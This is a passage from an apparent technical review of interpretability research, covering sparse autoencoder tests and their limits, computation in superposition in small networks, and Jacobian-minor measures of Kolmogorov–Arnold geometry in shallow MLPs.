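|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that the handicapped versions match trained SAEs, so these tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

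The conclusion about the tests is sound, but "match" is too strong. The headline comparison uses the best of the three versions for each test. The soft-frozen decoder supplies the near-ties in description and editing, while the frozen decoder supplies the one in probing. No single version does well throughout. With three seeds per version, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. (Editing scores at the two other layers they tested were all close to 0.5, so only layer 12 tells us much about editing.)

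Training can also move the soft-frozen directions considerably closer to real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature orthogonal to that point, while the typical cosine between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is 0.02. Raising the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with such a feature, and editing scored 0.68 under that limit.

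The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and it scored much lower on editing. Its good probing score is less surprising because probing uses only the latent values, which come from a trained encoder. Shi and colleagues also point out that each version still trains whatever it doesn't freeze.

A clear description of a direction is weak evidence that the direction is one of the network's features. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated directions in the language model BERT. People found a pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Some automatic tests have worse problems. Chanin (2026) used artificial data to check the SAEBench score for removing misleading correlations. A dictionary given the true directions and exact values ranked below 11 of 35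 trained SAEs.

### Tests that trained dictionaries pass

Trained dictionaries do outperform random ones on harder tests. On the name-completion task described earlier, Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents could reproduce the effect of swapping in an activation from an altered sentence. A dictionary with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

Researchers can also randomize the transformer instead of the dictionary. The chess SAEs described earlier recovered far more of the board from a trained transformer than from an untrained one. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similarly clear difference in stability. SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared a large set of latents, while those trained on a GPT-2 with random weights shared almost none. Descriptions of the random model's latents could still score highly.

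In SAEBench, SAE latents also scored higher than alternatives that need no labels (neurons, principal components and residual stream coordinates), both on how well they could be described and on probing with few units. SAEs evidently pick up structure the network learned, even if many individual latents don't correspond to its features.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The difference between an activation and its reconstruction, h − ĥ, would matter little if it were small and patternless. It is neither. In a 2025 study that Shi and colleagues describe, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of variance that SAEs of different sizes failed to explain at one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

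unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. By this formula, an SAE with 16,384 latents leaves 31% unexplained, and one 64 times as large still leaves 22%. If the trend continued, no SAE of this kind would get below about 19%.

A linear map from the original activation can partly predict the error in a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction. The R² for the error vector, averaged over its coordinates, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs, and a separate prediction of the error's squared length had an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. SAEs of different sizes also tended to fail on the same tokens. With the number of active latents held fixed, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed about the same. This suggests that the predictable part includes features that a larger dictionary would learn, though it doesn't show that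 those features are interpretable.

The network uses some of what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Leaving out either part of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to that part's size. Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to describe a model's computations and found that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model's performance. An explanation that includes only latents can therefore omit something the computation needs.

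### Curves covered by many latents

Some errors arise when one-dimensional latents are used to represent curved features, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve. In *shattering*, the latents divide the curve into nearly separate pieces. In *dilution*, many overlapping and partly redundant latents cover the curve.

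Researchers trained five types of SAE on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and reconstructed each curve by adding latents one at a time, in order of usefulness. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more latents than dimensions occupied by the curve, which suggests dilution. For the curve representing years, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Someone looking at only one of these latents would not guess that it was part of a timeline.

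Grouping the latents can recover the curve. Grouping them by similar direction worked poorly, but grouping them by which ones tend to be active together separated the groups for colours, days and temperature. The same method also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this geometry explains several complaints about SAEs, because different runs can cover the same curve in different ways and steering along one latent pushes the activation off the curve. That may well be right for curved features, but it can't be the whole explanation, because SAEs also fail on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, where every feature is a straight direction.

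### Probes built on latents

If latents matched the concepts people care about, a classifier that reads latent values (an SAE probe) should need less data than one that reads the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025, summarised by Shi and colleagues) tested SAE probes in four settings where they should help most: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better than ordinary logistic regression on some datasets, but worse on average in all four settings. Combining them with ordinary probes didn't consistently improve results.

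Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after testing how well different methods detected 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Differences of means and linear probes were among the best detectors, and five supervised methods beat SAE latents. For the smaller model, however, the SAE had been trained on a different version of the model than the one they tested. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results and made SAE research a lower priority.

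An SAE probe is at a disadvantage because the latents are computed from the activation and lose some of its information. They can help only if they arrange what remains more conveniently for the probe. Linear probes also performed better in later work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on artificial data. In that work, changing the number of active latents traded off missed detections against false ones, so some of the gap may depend on the SAE's settings.

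### The case for dictionaries

Supporters of SAEs can argue that a dictionary is meant to suggest concepts nobody asked about, so detecting a known concept is the wrong test. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to deception, flattery and security flaws in code, and artificially activating some of them changed the model's output as their descriptions predicted. These were selected successes with steering strengths tuned by hand, so they show that SAEs can find useful candidates but not how often they do.

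A dictionary can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating it as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the features a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests rather than SAEs themselves.

Matryoshka training counteracts absorption. Other methods reduce instability, but each has a drawback. In the GPT-2 comparison, a ReLU with a sparsity penalty nearly eliminated unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance with about 62 active latents, against 89% for TopK with 64. Gerasimov and colleagues produced an SAE that was more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and trained briefly from there. This method requires training several SAEs first.

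### Faults of the method and of the hypothesis

When a sparse dictionary fails on artificial data made entirely of sparse directions, the failure must come from the method. Absorption and hedging both occur on such data, and two orthogonal features are enough to produce them. Sparse dictionaries also miss rare features in such data. When Korznikov and colleagues made some artificial features much more frequent than others, three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and all four explained 71% of the variance.

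The cause of seed instability is harder to identify. Crowding many straight directions into a plane produces it, but a curve could too, and we can't tell from the latents alone which of the two a network contains.

Curved features are evidence against only the strong form of the hypothesis. A dictionary that gave each feature a subspace of a few dimensions instead of a single direction might represent them better.

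The unexplained residual could be more serious, because Engels and colleagues suggest that part of it is a dense component, which is active on most inputs and which no short sum of directions would capture. This is plausible because Gao and colleagues found that larger SAEs barely reduced the error on structureless random data, so a similar component in a real network would leave an error floor like the one in the fitted formula. But that floor is extrapolated beyond the SAE sizes anyone measured, and the estimate of the dense part assumes that the errors an SAE introduces can't be predicted linearly from the activation. If that assumption is wrong, the dense part is smaller than estimated.

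## Computing new features within one layer

Probes and sparse dictionaries look for features that a layer already stores. But a network also has to produce features that no earlier layer had, such as "is in French and mentions a dog". Let f₁ be 1 if a text is in French, f₂ be 1 if it mentions a dog, and both be 0 otherwise. The new feature should be 1 only when both are 1. No weighted sum a·f₁ + b·f₂ + c can do this. It has to be 0 when neither property is present, so c = 0, and it has to be 0 when only one is present, so a and b must be 0 too. A single ReLU neuron is enough:

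ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

A linear probe can detect a combination of two properties even if the layer has not computed it as a new feature. The sum f₁ + f₂ is 2 when both properties are present and at most 1 otherwise, so a probe with a threshold of 1.5 detects the combination perfectly in a layer that only stores the two parts. The sum is of little use to a later neuron that adds up many signals, because either part alone already gives it half the full signal. Here, a layer has computed the new feature if a linear readout returns nearly the right value on every permitted input, including nearly 0 when only one part is present.

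If each new feature needs its own neuron, computing one feature for every pair of 1,000 existing features takes 499,500 neurons. This raises the question of whether a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons.

### Absolute values with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which were usually 0 and otherwise between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution needs two neurons per feature. With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution.

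They then gave the network 100 features and 40 neurons, making each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. Each neuron responded to a single feature when features were often active, but many neurons responded to several when features were sparse. A shared neuron typically had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others, so the main feature caused nearly all of its strongest activations. Many neurons in language models look similar, in that their strong activations have a clear meaning but their weak ones are hard to interpret.

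In one of these networks, Elhage and colleagues traced how the sharing worked. One neuron computes

ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

and adds half of its value to the first output and twice its value to the second. If x₂ = −1 and x₁ = 0, the neuron's value is ½. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives an unwanted ¼. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's value is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives an unwanted 4. With equal weights, the error would be 1 in both cases. The unequal weights concentrate nearly all the damage in one place, where another neuron can deal with it by subtracting a large amount from the second output whenever x₁ is positive. The total becomes negative, and the ReLU at the output turns it into 0.

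As in the storage models, sharing causes an error when both features are active, because the second output can then wrongly be 0. It's hard to say how much the sharing helped. Changing the sparsity also changes the task, so the losses at different sparsities aren't comparable.

### Universal AND

For a general account of how much a layer can compute, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, chose a task called *Universal AND*. The input is a list of d yes-or-no features, of which at most k are active, and the layer must make the AND of every pair linearly readable. Their construction has four steps:

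1. Connect each input to each neuron with weight 1 with some small probability q, and with weight 0 otherwise.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1.
3. Apply the ReLU. A neuron with no active inputs or just one now outputs 0, a neuron with two outputs 1, and a neuron with three outputs 2.
4. To read "A and B", average the outputs of all neurons connected to both A and B.

No neuron is dedicated to a single pair of inputs. Suppose four neurons each receive A, B and a different third input (C, D, E or F).

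| Active inputs | Neuron ABC | Neuron ABD | Neuron ABE | Neuron ABF | Average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

In the last two rows, C adds a false signal through the one neuron it shares with A and B. Averaging with the other three neurons reduces it to 0.25. If C, D and E are all active along with A, the average rises to 0.75, which is closer to a yes than a no, so the construction needs sparse inputs.

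Other active inputs cause errors in the reading for a pair A and B, because each is connected to a fraction q of the neurons that A and B share. If k inputs are active, including A but not B, the other k − 1 produce an average false signal of (k − 1)q. With 10,000 neurons and q = 0.1, a pair shares about 100 neurons. If three inputs are active, the reading is about 0.2 for a pair with one active member and about 1.1 for a pair with both active. A threshold of 0.5 will nearly always tell these apart. With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons can therefore detect all 499,500 possible pairs, which would take 499,500 neurons if each pair had its own.

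Making q smaller reduces the false signals, but it also leaves fewer neurons to average over. Hänni and colleagues set q to log²(d)/√m, where m is the number of neurons, and prove that, for a fixed k, a width proportional to log⁸(d)/ε² keeps every reading within ε of the correct value. This width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the formula describes behavior at very large d. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, log⁸(d) is about 25 billion, using logarithms to base 2. With ε = 0.1 and the unknown constant set to 1, the width would be 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs. The small example needs relatively fewer neurons because it allows an error of 0.2 and lets a small fraction of readings exceed that limit.

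So far, each input has had its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition instead, the layer has to read them approximately before combining them, and Hänni and colleagues' bound on the width grows to about √d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Why computing needs more room than storing

For a fixed k, a layer can store d′ features in a width proportional to log d′. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove, by counting the possible tasks, that computing d′ features generally takes a width of about √d′.

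Take a list of d′ different pairs of inputs. A task is an ordering of that list: output 1 must be the AND of a certain pair, output 2 the AND of another, and so on. There are d′! orderings. Now suppose that one architecture can perform all of these tasks, and that only its parameters determine which one it performs. Two different tasks then need different parameters, because the same parameters would give the same outputs. With B bits of parameters there are only 2^B possible settings, so

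B ≥ log₂(d′!) ≈ d′·log₂ d′ − 1.44·d′

A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has a number of bits proportional to m². The width m must therefore be at least proportional to √(d′ log d′).

For a million outputs, the bound is about 18.5 million bits, so a single square matrix with 8 bits per weight would need a width of about 1,500. For a trillion outputs, it would need a width of about 2.2 million. The width needed to store the outputs, rather than compute them, grows with log d′, so it only doubles over the same range.

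The smaller network is still too small even if it is allowed some errors. Adler and Shavit choose a large set of tasks that differ on so many inputs that no single network can have few enough errors on two of them. But the share of errors has to be measured on inputs that activate one of the d′ listed pairs. Most other pairs of inputs should produce no output, so a network that always outputs 0 could make few errors on them.

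The bound depends on several conditions:

- One architecture must be able to perform every task in the family. A network built for a single task can be smaller.
- The order of the outputs matters. If any order will do, there are fewer tasks to tell apart and the bound is weaker.
- The step from bits to width assumes a fixed number of square layers and a fixed precision.

The first condition explains why Universal AND does not break the bound, even though its width grows more slowly than the square root of its number of outputs. Universal AND is one fixed task that uses the same random connections for every pair. The readout weights determine which pair is read and where the result goes, and they don't count toward the layer's width.

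Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their bound, with a width of about √d′·log d′ and exact answers when at most two inputs are active. When each input appears in only a few outputs, the network assigns each output its own random set of neurons and routes both of its inputs there. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a random set to each input and use the neurons where these sets overlap, which suits inputs that take part in many pairs. Shi and colleagues describe later work by Adler and colleagues that found signs of routing by output in the weights of small networks trained on ANDs. Allowing up to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor that grows exponentially with k.

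If a language model resembles these networks, the number of features it can compute should be roughly proportional to its number of parameters. This limit is much lower than the exponential number of directions that fit in its activation space. But the theorem does not apply to any particular trained model, which has to perform only its own task.

### The dispute over compressed computation

Constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. The best-known attempt to observe whether it does is in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). A network with 50 ReLU neurons was trained to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse inputs xᵢ between −1 and 1. A residual stream with 1,000 dimensions carried the inputs along fixed random directions, so the neurons only had to compute the ReLU part.

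The obvious solution uses one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. When an ignored function's feature is active, the average squared error is 1/6. Half of the input values are negative, where the ReLU should output zero and there is no error, and the error on the positive half averages 1/3. Averaged over all 100 functions, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better, which suggested that its 50 neurons were computing more than 50 functions. The researchers called this *compressed computation*. They avoided the term "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than that term implies.

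Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. The 100 random directions in the stream overlap slightly, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. Reading the stream along these directions therefore returns Gx instead of x, where G is their Gram matrix, and the neurons have to make up the difference. What they are really trained to produce is

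ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − G

The term Mx is linear and mixes a little of every input into every output. Bhagat and colleagues replaced the network with a plain layer trained on this target and varied M. The advantage on sparse inputs disappeared when M was zero, grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03, and then shrank. A random M worked about as well as the original one. When they removed M from a trained network and continued training, the loss went straight back to that of the obvious solution, so M hadn't merely helped training find better weights.

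This is strong evidence that the lower loss came from the mixing term. It is less clear how the network uses that term. Its neurons mostly read and write in the 50 directions with the largest singular values of I + M, but a network that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone reproduced only part of the improvement. Shi and colleagues add that the results are single runs without error bars.

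Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). The network again learned half of the 100 functions and dropped the rest when trained on squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Heimersheim coauthored all three papers, so much of this dispute consists of researchers correcting their own work.

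The exponent could matter because it can change which set of errors gives the lower total. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.125, so dropping a feature gives the lower total, but the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so spreading the error across both features does. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same even spread of errors.

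Most of the mechanism is understood. The weights from inputs to neurons fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other slightly below zero. The large weights connect each feature to a *codeword* of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. An active feature with a positive value activates the neurons in its codeword, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. The output weights are close to a scaled *pseudoinverse* of the input weights, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none.

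Several tests support this account:

- Moving the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature's codeword made the other feature the largest output, for every pair with codewords of equal length.
- Keeping the trained network's codewords but replacing all its weights with a formula that has three adjustable numbers gave a loss 1.13 times the original. Ignoring half of the functions gives 28 times the original.
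- An artificial code with five neurons per feature and little overlap between codewords did about as well, at 1.12 times. The particular codewords that training picks evidently matter little, as long as they don't overlap much.

The computation is only approximate. When a single feature is active, its output is about 0.81 times the correct value. Shrinking every output also shrinks the false signals that leak into the outputs of the many inactive features. The large weights tend to be smaller for neurons that belong to more codewords, but part of their variation remains unexplained.

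Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, found similar binary codes in a network that had to report which inputs were active. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records each member of a set by marking several shared positions, much as a codeword does. *Computation in superposition*, a post describing two handcrafted models, examines a task closer to language, recognising valid pairs of first and last names. A network trained on this task only partly used the handcrafted mechanism.

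Small networks can learn to compute more functions than they have neurons, but whether they do depends on details of the training. Squared error led to sharing in the absolute-value network but not in this one, possibly because only the absolute-value network had a ReLU at its output to remove negative interference. Language models are usually trained on the probability they give to the next token, not on either of these errors, so we can't tell from these experiments which solution to expect in them.

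### Random layers compute ANDs too

A layer can make ANDs readable without any training at all. Take a layer with no bias whose weights are +1 or −1 at random. For any two inputs A and B, about a quarter of the neurons have each combination of signs. Suppose no other input is active:

| Weights from A and B | A only | B only | Both | Readout weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +½ |
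| +1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| −1 and +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| −1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +½ |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The weighted sum is exactly "A and B". A different pair divides the same neurons into different groups, so every pair has its own readout. Other active inputs push each neuron up or down at random, and averaging over the many neurons in each group removes most of this noise. Hänni and colleagues prove this for weights drawn from a normal distribution. For a fixed number of active inputs, the error falls roughly as 1/√m.

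Training can end up close to this. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on Universal AND with 100 inputs, exactly three of them active, and usually 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Every neuron read every input with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern, unlike the sparse connections in Hänni and colleagues' first construction. The readout used the same four groups as in the table. The network spread every AND over all its neurons, even when it had enough to give each pair its own. Newgas argues, using rough approximations, that when few inputs are active, the benefit of averaging over more neurons outweighs the extra noise. Weight decay also favours many small weights over a few large ones.

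Newgas then froze the input weights at random values and trained only the readout. The pattern of readout weights was similar, and the learned two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. A random layer with a trained readout therefore provides most of what looks like a learned circuit for "A and B". However, with ten or more active inputs, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs, some networks output something close to 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of computing the AND.

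A probe that accurately recovers "A and B" is therefore only weak evidence that training built a circuit for it. Hänni and colleagues also warn that some sparse autoencoder latents may be readable by-products that play no part in the model's computation.

Such by-products could explain a puzzle in language models. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) found that linear probes can often detect the XOR of two properties, which is true when exactly one of them holds. A threshold on a weighted sum of the two properties can detect AND but not XOR, so something nonlinear must have happened earlier in the network. Yet some of the combinations look useless, such as the XOR of whether a statement is true and whether the word "banana" is present. One commenter on the post suggested that the network represents one property slightly differently when the other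 is present, because the same components handle both, and that a probe picks up the difference. Another suggested that early layers compute many combinations that later layers might use. The result on random layers makes the by-product explanation plausible without further assumptions, though the network could still learn some XORs because they are useful, such as those involving the word "not".

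Probes can also fail in a new way when XORs are readable. If B is absent from all the training examples, "A" and "A XOR B" have identical labels, and a probe that learns the XOR will get A wrong whenever B is present. Newgas calculates that in the two-valued circuit, reading the XOR takes considerably larger weights than reading A. The usual penalties on large weights should therefore make the probe more likely to learn A, which may be why probes generalise as often as they do.

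Showing that a language model computes "A and B" and uses the result would require two tests. First, a probe for "A and B" should find a clearly stronger signal in the trained model than in the same model with random weights. Second, changing that signal without changing the readings of A and B should make later layers respond as they would if A and B were both present. If both tests succeed, the signal is hard to explain as a by-product.

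## Jacobian measures of how a hidden layer mixes its inputs

Probes and sparse dictionaries start from the activation vectors a layer produces. Another approach is to change the layer's inputs slightly and see which hidden units respond. This needs no labels or dictionary, and it shows directly which inputs each unit combines near a given data point.

The *Jacobian* J of a hidden layer collects these responses at one data point x. Its entry in row j and column i is the partial derivative ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which hidden unit j changes as input i changes. Row j therefore lists the inputs that unit j responds to near x. For a layer that computes h = σ(Ax + b), where σ is the activation function and zⱼ is the weighted sum (plus bias) entering unit j,

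Jⱼᵢ = σ′(zⱼ)·Aⱼᵢ

The Jacobian J is the weight matrix A with each row scaled by the slope of that unit's activation function. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so J is A with some rows set to zero. Most of the experiments below use GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU whose slope is close to 0 for very negative sums and close to 1 for very positive ones.

A row of the Jacobian can be close to zero for two reasons. If the unit's weights are tiny, its output barely depends on its inputs anywhere, so the unit is effectively dead. If only the slope of its activation function is tiny, the unit barely responds near this data point but may respond elsewhere.

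The "French and dog" neuron from the previous section, ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), shows how local this information is. If its inputs range from 0 to 1, its row of the Jacobian is (0, 0) at (0.2, 0.3) and (1, 1) at (0.9, 0.8). The neuron looks dead at the first point and like a plain sum at the second. We have to compare many data points to see that it computes something like AND.

### Minors and the participation ratio

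Each row of J describes one hidden unit. A *minor* measures how a group of k inputs drives a group of k hidden units. It is the determinant of the k × k block of J formed by the units' rows and the inputs' columns. For two inputs and two units, the block has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the minor is ad − bc. Its absolute value is the factor by which the layer scales the area of a tiny square of inputs when it maps them to those two units. If the rows are (1, 1) and (2, 2), the minor is 0 because both units, though they respond strongly, respond to the same combination of inputs and so track only one quantity between them.

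The *participation ratio* measures whether a few minors dominate. It is the sum of the minors' absolute values (the L1 norm) divided by the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). Take two layers with two inputs and three units each:

| Rows of J | Absolute minors, units 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | L1 norm | L2 norm | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
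| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | √3 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

In the first layer, only one pair of units has a nonzero minor, while in the second, all pairs have minors of equal size. The ratio ranges from 1, when only one minor is nonzero, to √N, when N minors are equal in size.

This measure depends on the choice of axes. The columns of the second Jacobian, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), span a plane in the space of the three units. If we rotate that space so that the plane contains the first two axes, the third row becomes zero, the minors become √3, 0 and 0, and the participation ratio drops to 1, although a linear readout could still recover the same information. The ratio therefore measures how the layer's responses line up with its neurons. It makes sense just after a ReLU or GeLU, which acts on each neuron separately, but not in a residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary.

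### What the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem suggests

The interest in minors comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. In a modern version, any continuous function f of n variables between 0 and 1 can be written as

f(x) = g(Φ₁(x)) + g(Φ₂(x)) + … + g(Φₘ(x))

where m is at least 2n + 1 and each Φⱼ is a sum of functions of one variable. This looks like a network with one hidden layer of m units. The inner functions Φⱼ are the same for every f, and only g depends on the function we want.

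In the proof, the inner functions resemble irregular staircases. With two inputs and five units, at least three of the five units are locally constant at almost every point, so at least three rows of J are zero there and at most one of the ten 2 × 2 minors is nonzero. The zero rows vary from point to point.

These flat steps let us construct g. On a small region where three units are constant, f barely changes, so we can set g to one third of f's value at each of the three constants. The constants must differ between regions, or g would need two values for the same input. The three flat units then add up to roughly f. The other two can each add an error of at most one third of f's maximum size, so the total error is at most about two thirds of that size. We then treat the remaining error as a new target and repeat. After ten rounds, less than 2% is left. With only four units, two would be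 flat and two active, and the error might not shrink at all, which is why the theorem uses 2n + 1 units.

Girosi and Poggio argued in 1989 that the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem was irrelevant to neural networks because its functions are so irregular. Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, accepts that such functions seem impossible to train but argues that the proof matters more than the statement. In the proof, the inner layer does not depend on f and only arranges the data to make the next step easy. Early layers of trained networks might do something similar. Freedman therefore proposed searching the Jacobians of trained networks for a few dominant minors, and imagined that these might mark groups of units forming a concept, such as a nose built from lines. That interpretation is still a thought experiment. Freedman also warned that minors could miss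 information that networks may hold along directions that don't match their neurons.

### Three-variable functions

Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, looked for this pattern in ordinary networks with three inputs, one hidden layer of 4 to 32 GeLU units and a linear output. They trained them on three targets: a linear function, random numbers, and a continuous version of XOR,

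sin(πx₁)·sin(πx₂)·sin(πx₃)

with inputs between −1 and 1. Flipping the sign of any one input flips the sign of the output, so no input is informative alone. Every network of a given width started from the same four sets of random weights, whatever its target.

They compared each network before and after training on four measures:

- *Zero rows*: how many rows in the table of minors are close to zero, where each row belongs to one group of hidden units.
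- *Participation ratio*: how far a few minors dominate.
- *Random rotation ratio*: the largest minor divided by its average size after 400 random rotations of the hidden space.
- *Column divergence*: how much the distribution of minors over groups of hidden units has changed since the start of training.

"Close to zero" needs a threshold, and they took it from the untrained networks. A threshold that 1% of single units fall below before training corresponds to about 3% of groups of three. These are the results for 32 hidden units:

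| | R² on training data | Participation ratio, single entries | Participation ratio, 3 × 3 minors | 3 × 3 minors close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 6.29 | 27.25 | about 3% |
| Linear | 1.00 | 6.31 | 26.62 | 3.7% |
| Random | 0.02 | 5.67 | 20.97 | 4.9% |
| XOR | 0.985 | 6.08 | 16.24 | 12.3% |

The XOR networks clearly moved towards the pattern in the proof but stayed far from it. In the ideal case, all but one of the 4,960 minors would be zero. Almost none of the near-zero rows stayed near zero on 99% of inputs, so dead units can't explain them.

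The random rotations test whether the large minors depend on the neuron axes. If three of seven units each copy one input and the rest do nothing, the largest 3 × 3 minor is 2.6 times its average after rotation. For a Jacobian of random normal numbers, this ratio is 0.84. The XOR networks had noticeably higher ratios, relative to their starting values, than the other networks for 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 minors, but not for single entries. Larger weights alone wouldn't produce this result, because multiplying the whole Jacobian by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged.

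It is less clear that the larger minors show units working in groups. In a one-layer network, each minor equals the product of the units' slopes times the corresponding minor of the weight matrix. If three units each have a slope of 0.1, each row shrinks tenfold but their 3 × 3 minors shrink a thousandfold. The pattern should therefore look stronger for larger groups even if units switch off individually. Freedman and Mulligan checked for this by counting the near-zero minors that near-zero minors of smaller groups could not explain. With the threshold used in the table, these made up 1.1% of the 3 × 3 minors in both the XOR and linear networks. The XOR network had more of them only with stricter thresholds.

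### The middle range of difficulty

Freedman and Mulligan next varied the difficulty of the task by replacing π in each sine with λπ, for values of λ from 0.5 to 1.5. A larger λ gives the function more waves. With 32 units, the pattern was clearest for λ between about 0.7 and 1.2, which they call the "Goldilocks regime". It was weaker for smoother functions, and above 1.2 the networks increasingly failed to learn.

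Within it, the concentration of minors was greatest near λ = 1.2, where R² was about 0.85, so a stronger pattern did not always mean a better fit. The concentration also peaked at about that R² while the original XOR networks were training. Freedman and Mulligan can't explain this peak.

Rotating the three inputs of the XOR function left most of the measures about the same, so the result doesn't depend on the function's waves lining up with the input axes. The random rotation ratio stayed above 1 but was about ten times smaller.

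For the random target, the result depended on batch size (the number of examples per training step). The table's networks used 250 examples per step. When Freedman and Mulligan used all 1,000, networks trained on random numbers developed a pattern almost as strong as XOR's, though they had no rule to learn. A second network trained on the frozen hidden layer could then memorize a noticeable part of the random training data, which it could not do when the hidden layer had been trained with smaller batches. This supports the idea that the layer had arranged its inputs usefully for a later step, and shows that the pattern can appear in a network that cannot predict new data.

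### A concentration scale from 0 to 1

A participation ratio is hard to compare between networks of different widths because its maximum, √N, grows with the number of minors. If two minors are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is √2 whether there are two minors in total or sixteen. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, divide each minor's absolute value by the total, which gives a list of proportions p₁, …, p_N, and measure how unevenly they are spread:

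C_α = 1 − H_α/log N, where H_α = log(p₁^α + … + p_N^α)/(1 − α)

H_α is the *Rényi entropy*, a measure of spread with an adjustable setting α. C_α is 0 when all minors are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. A small α gives more weight to the small minors, and as α grows, the largest minor increasingly determines the result. For α = 2, the formula becomes

C₂ = 1 − 2·log(participation ratio)/log N

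Two equal minors out of two now score 0, and two out of sixteen score 0.75.

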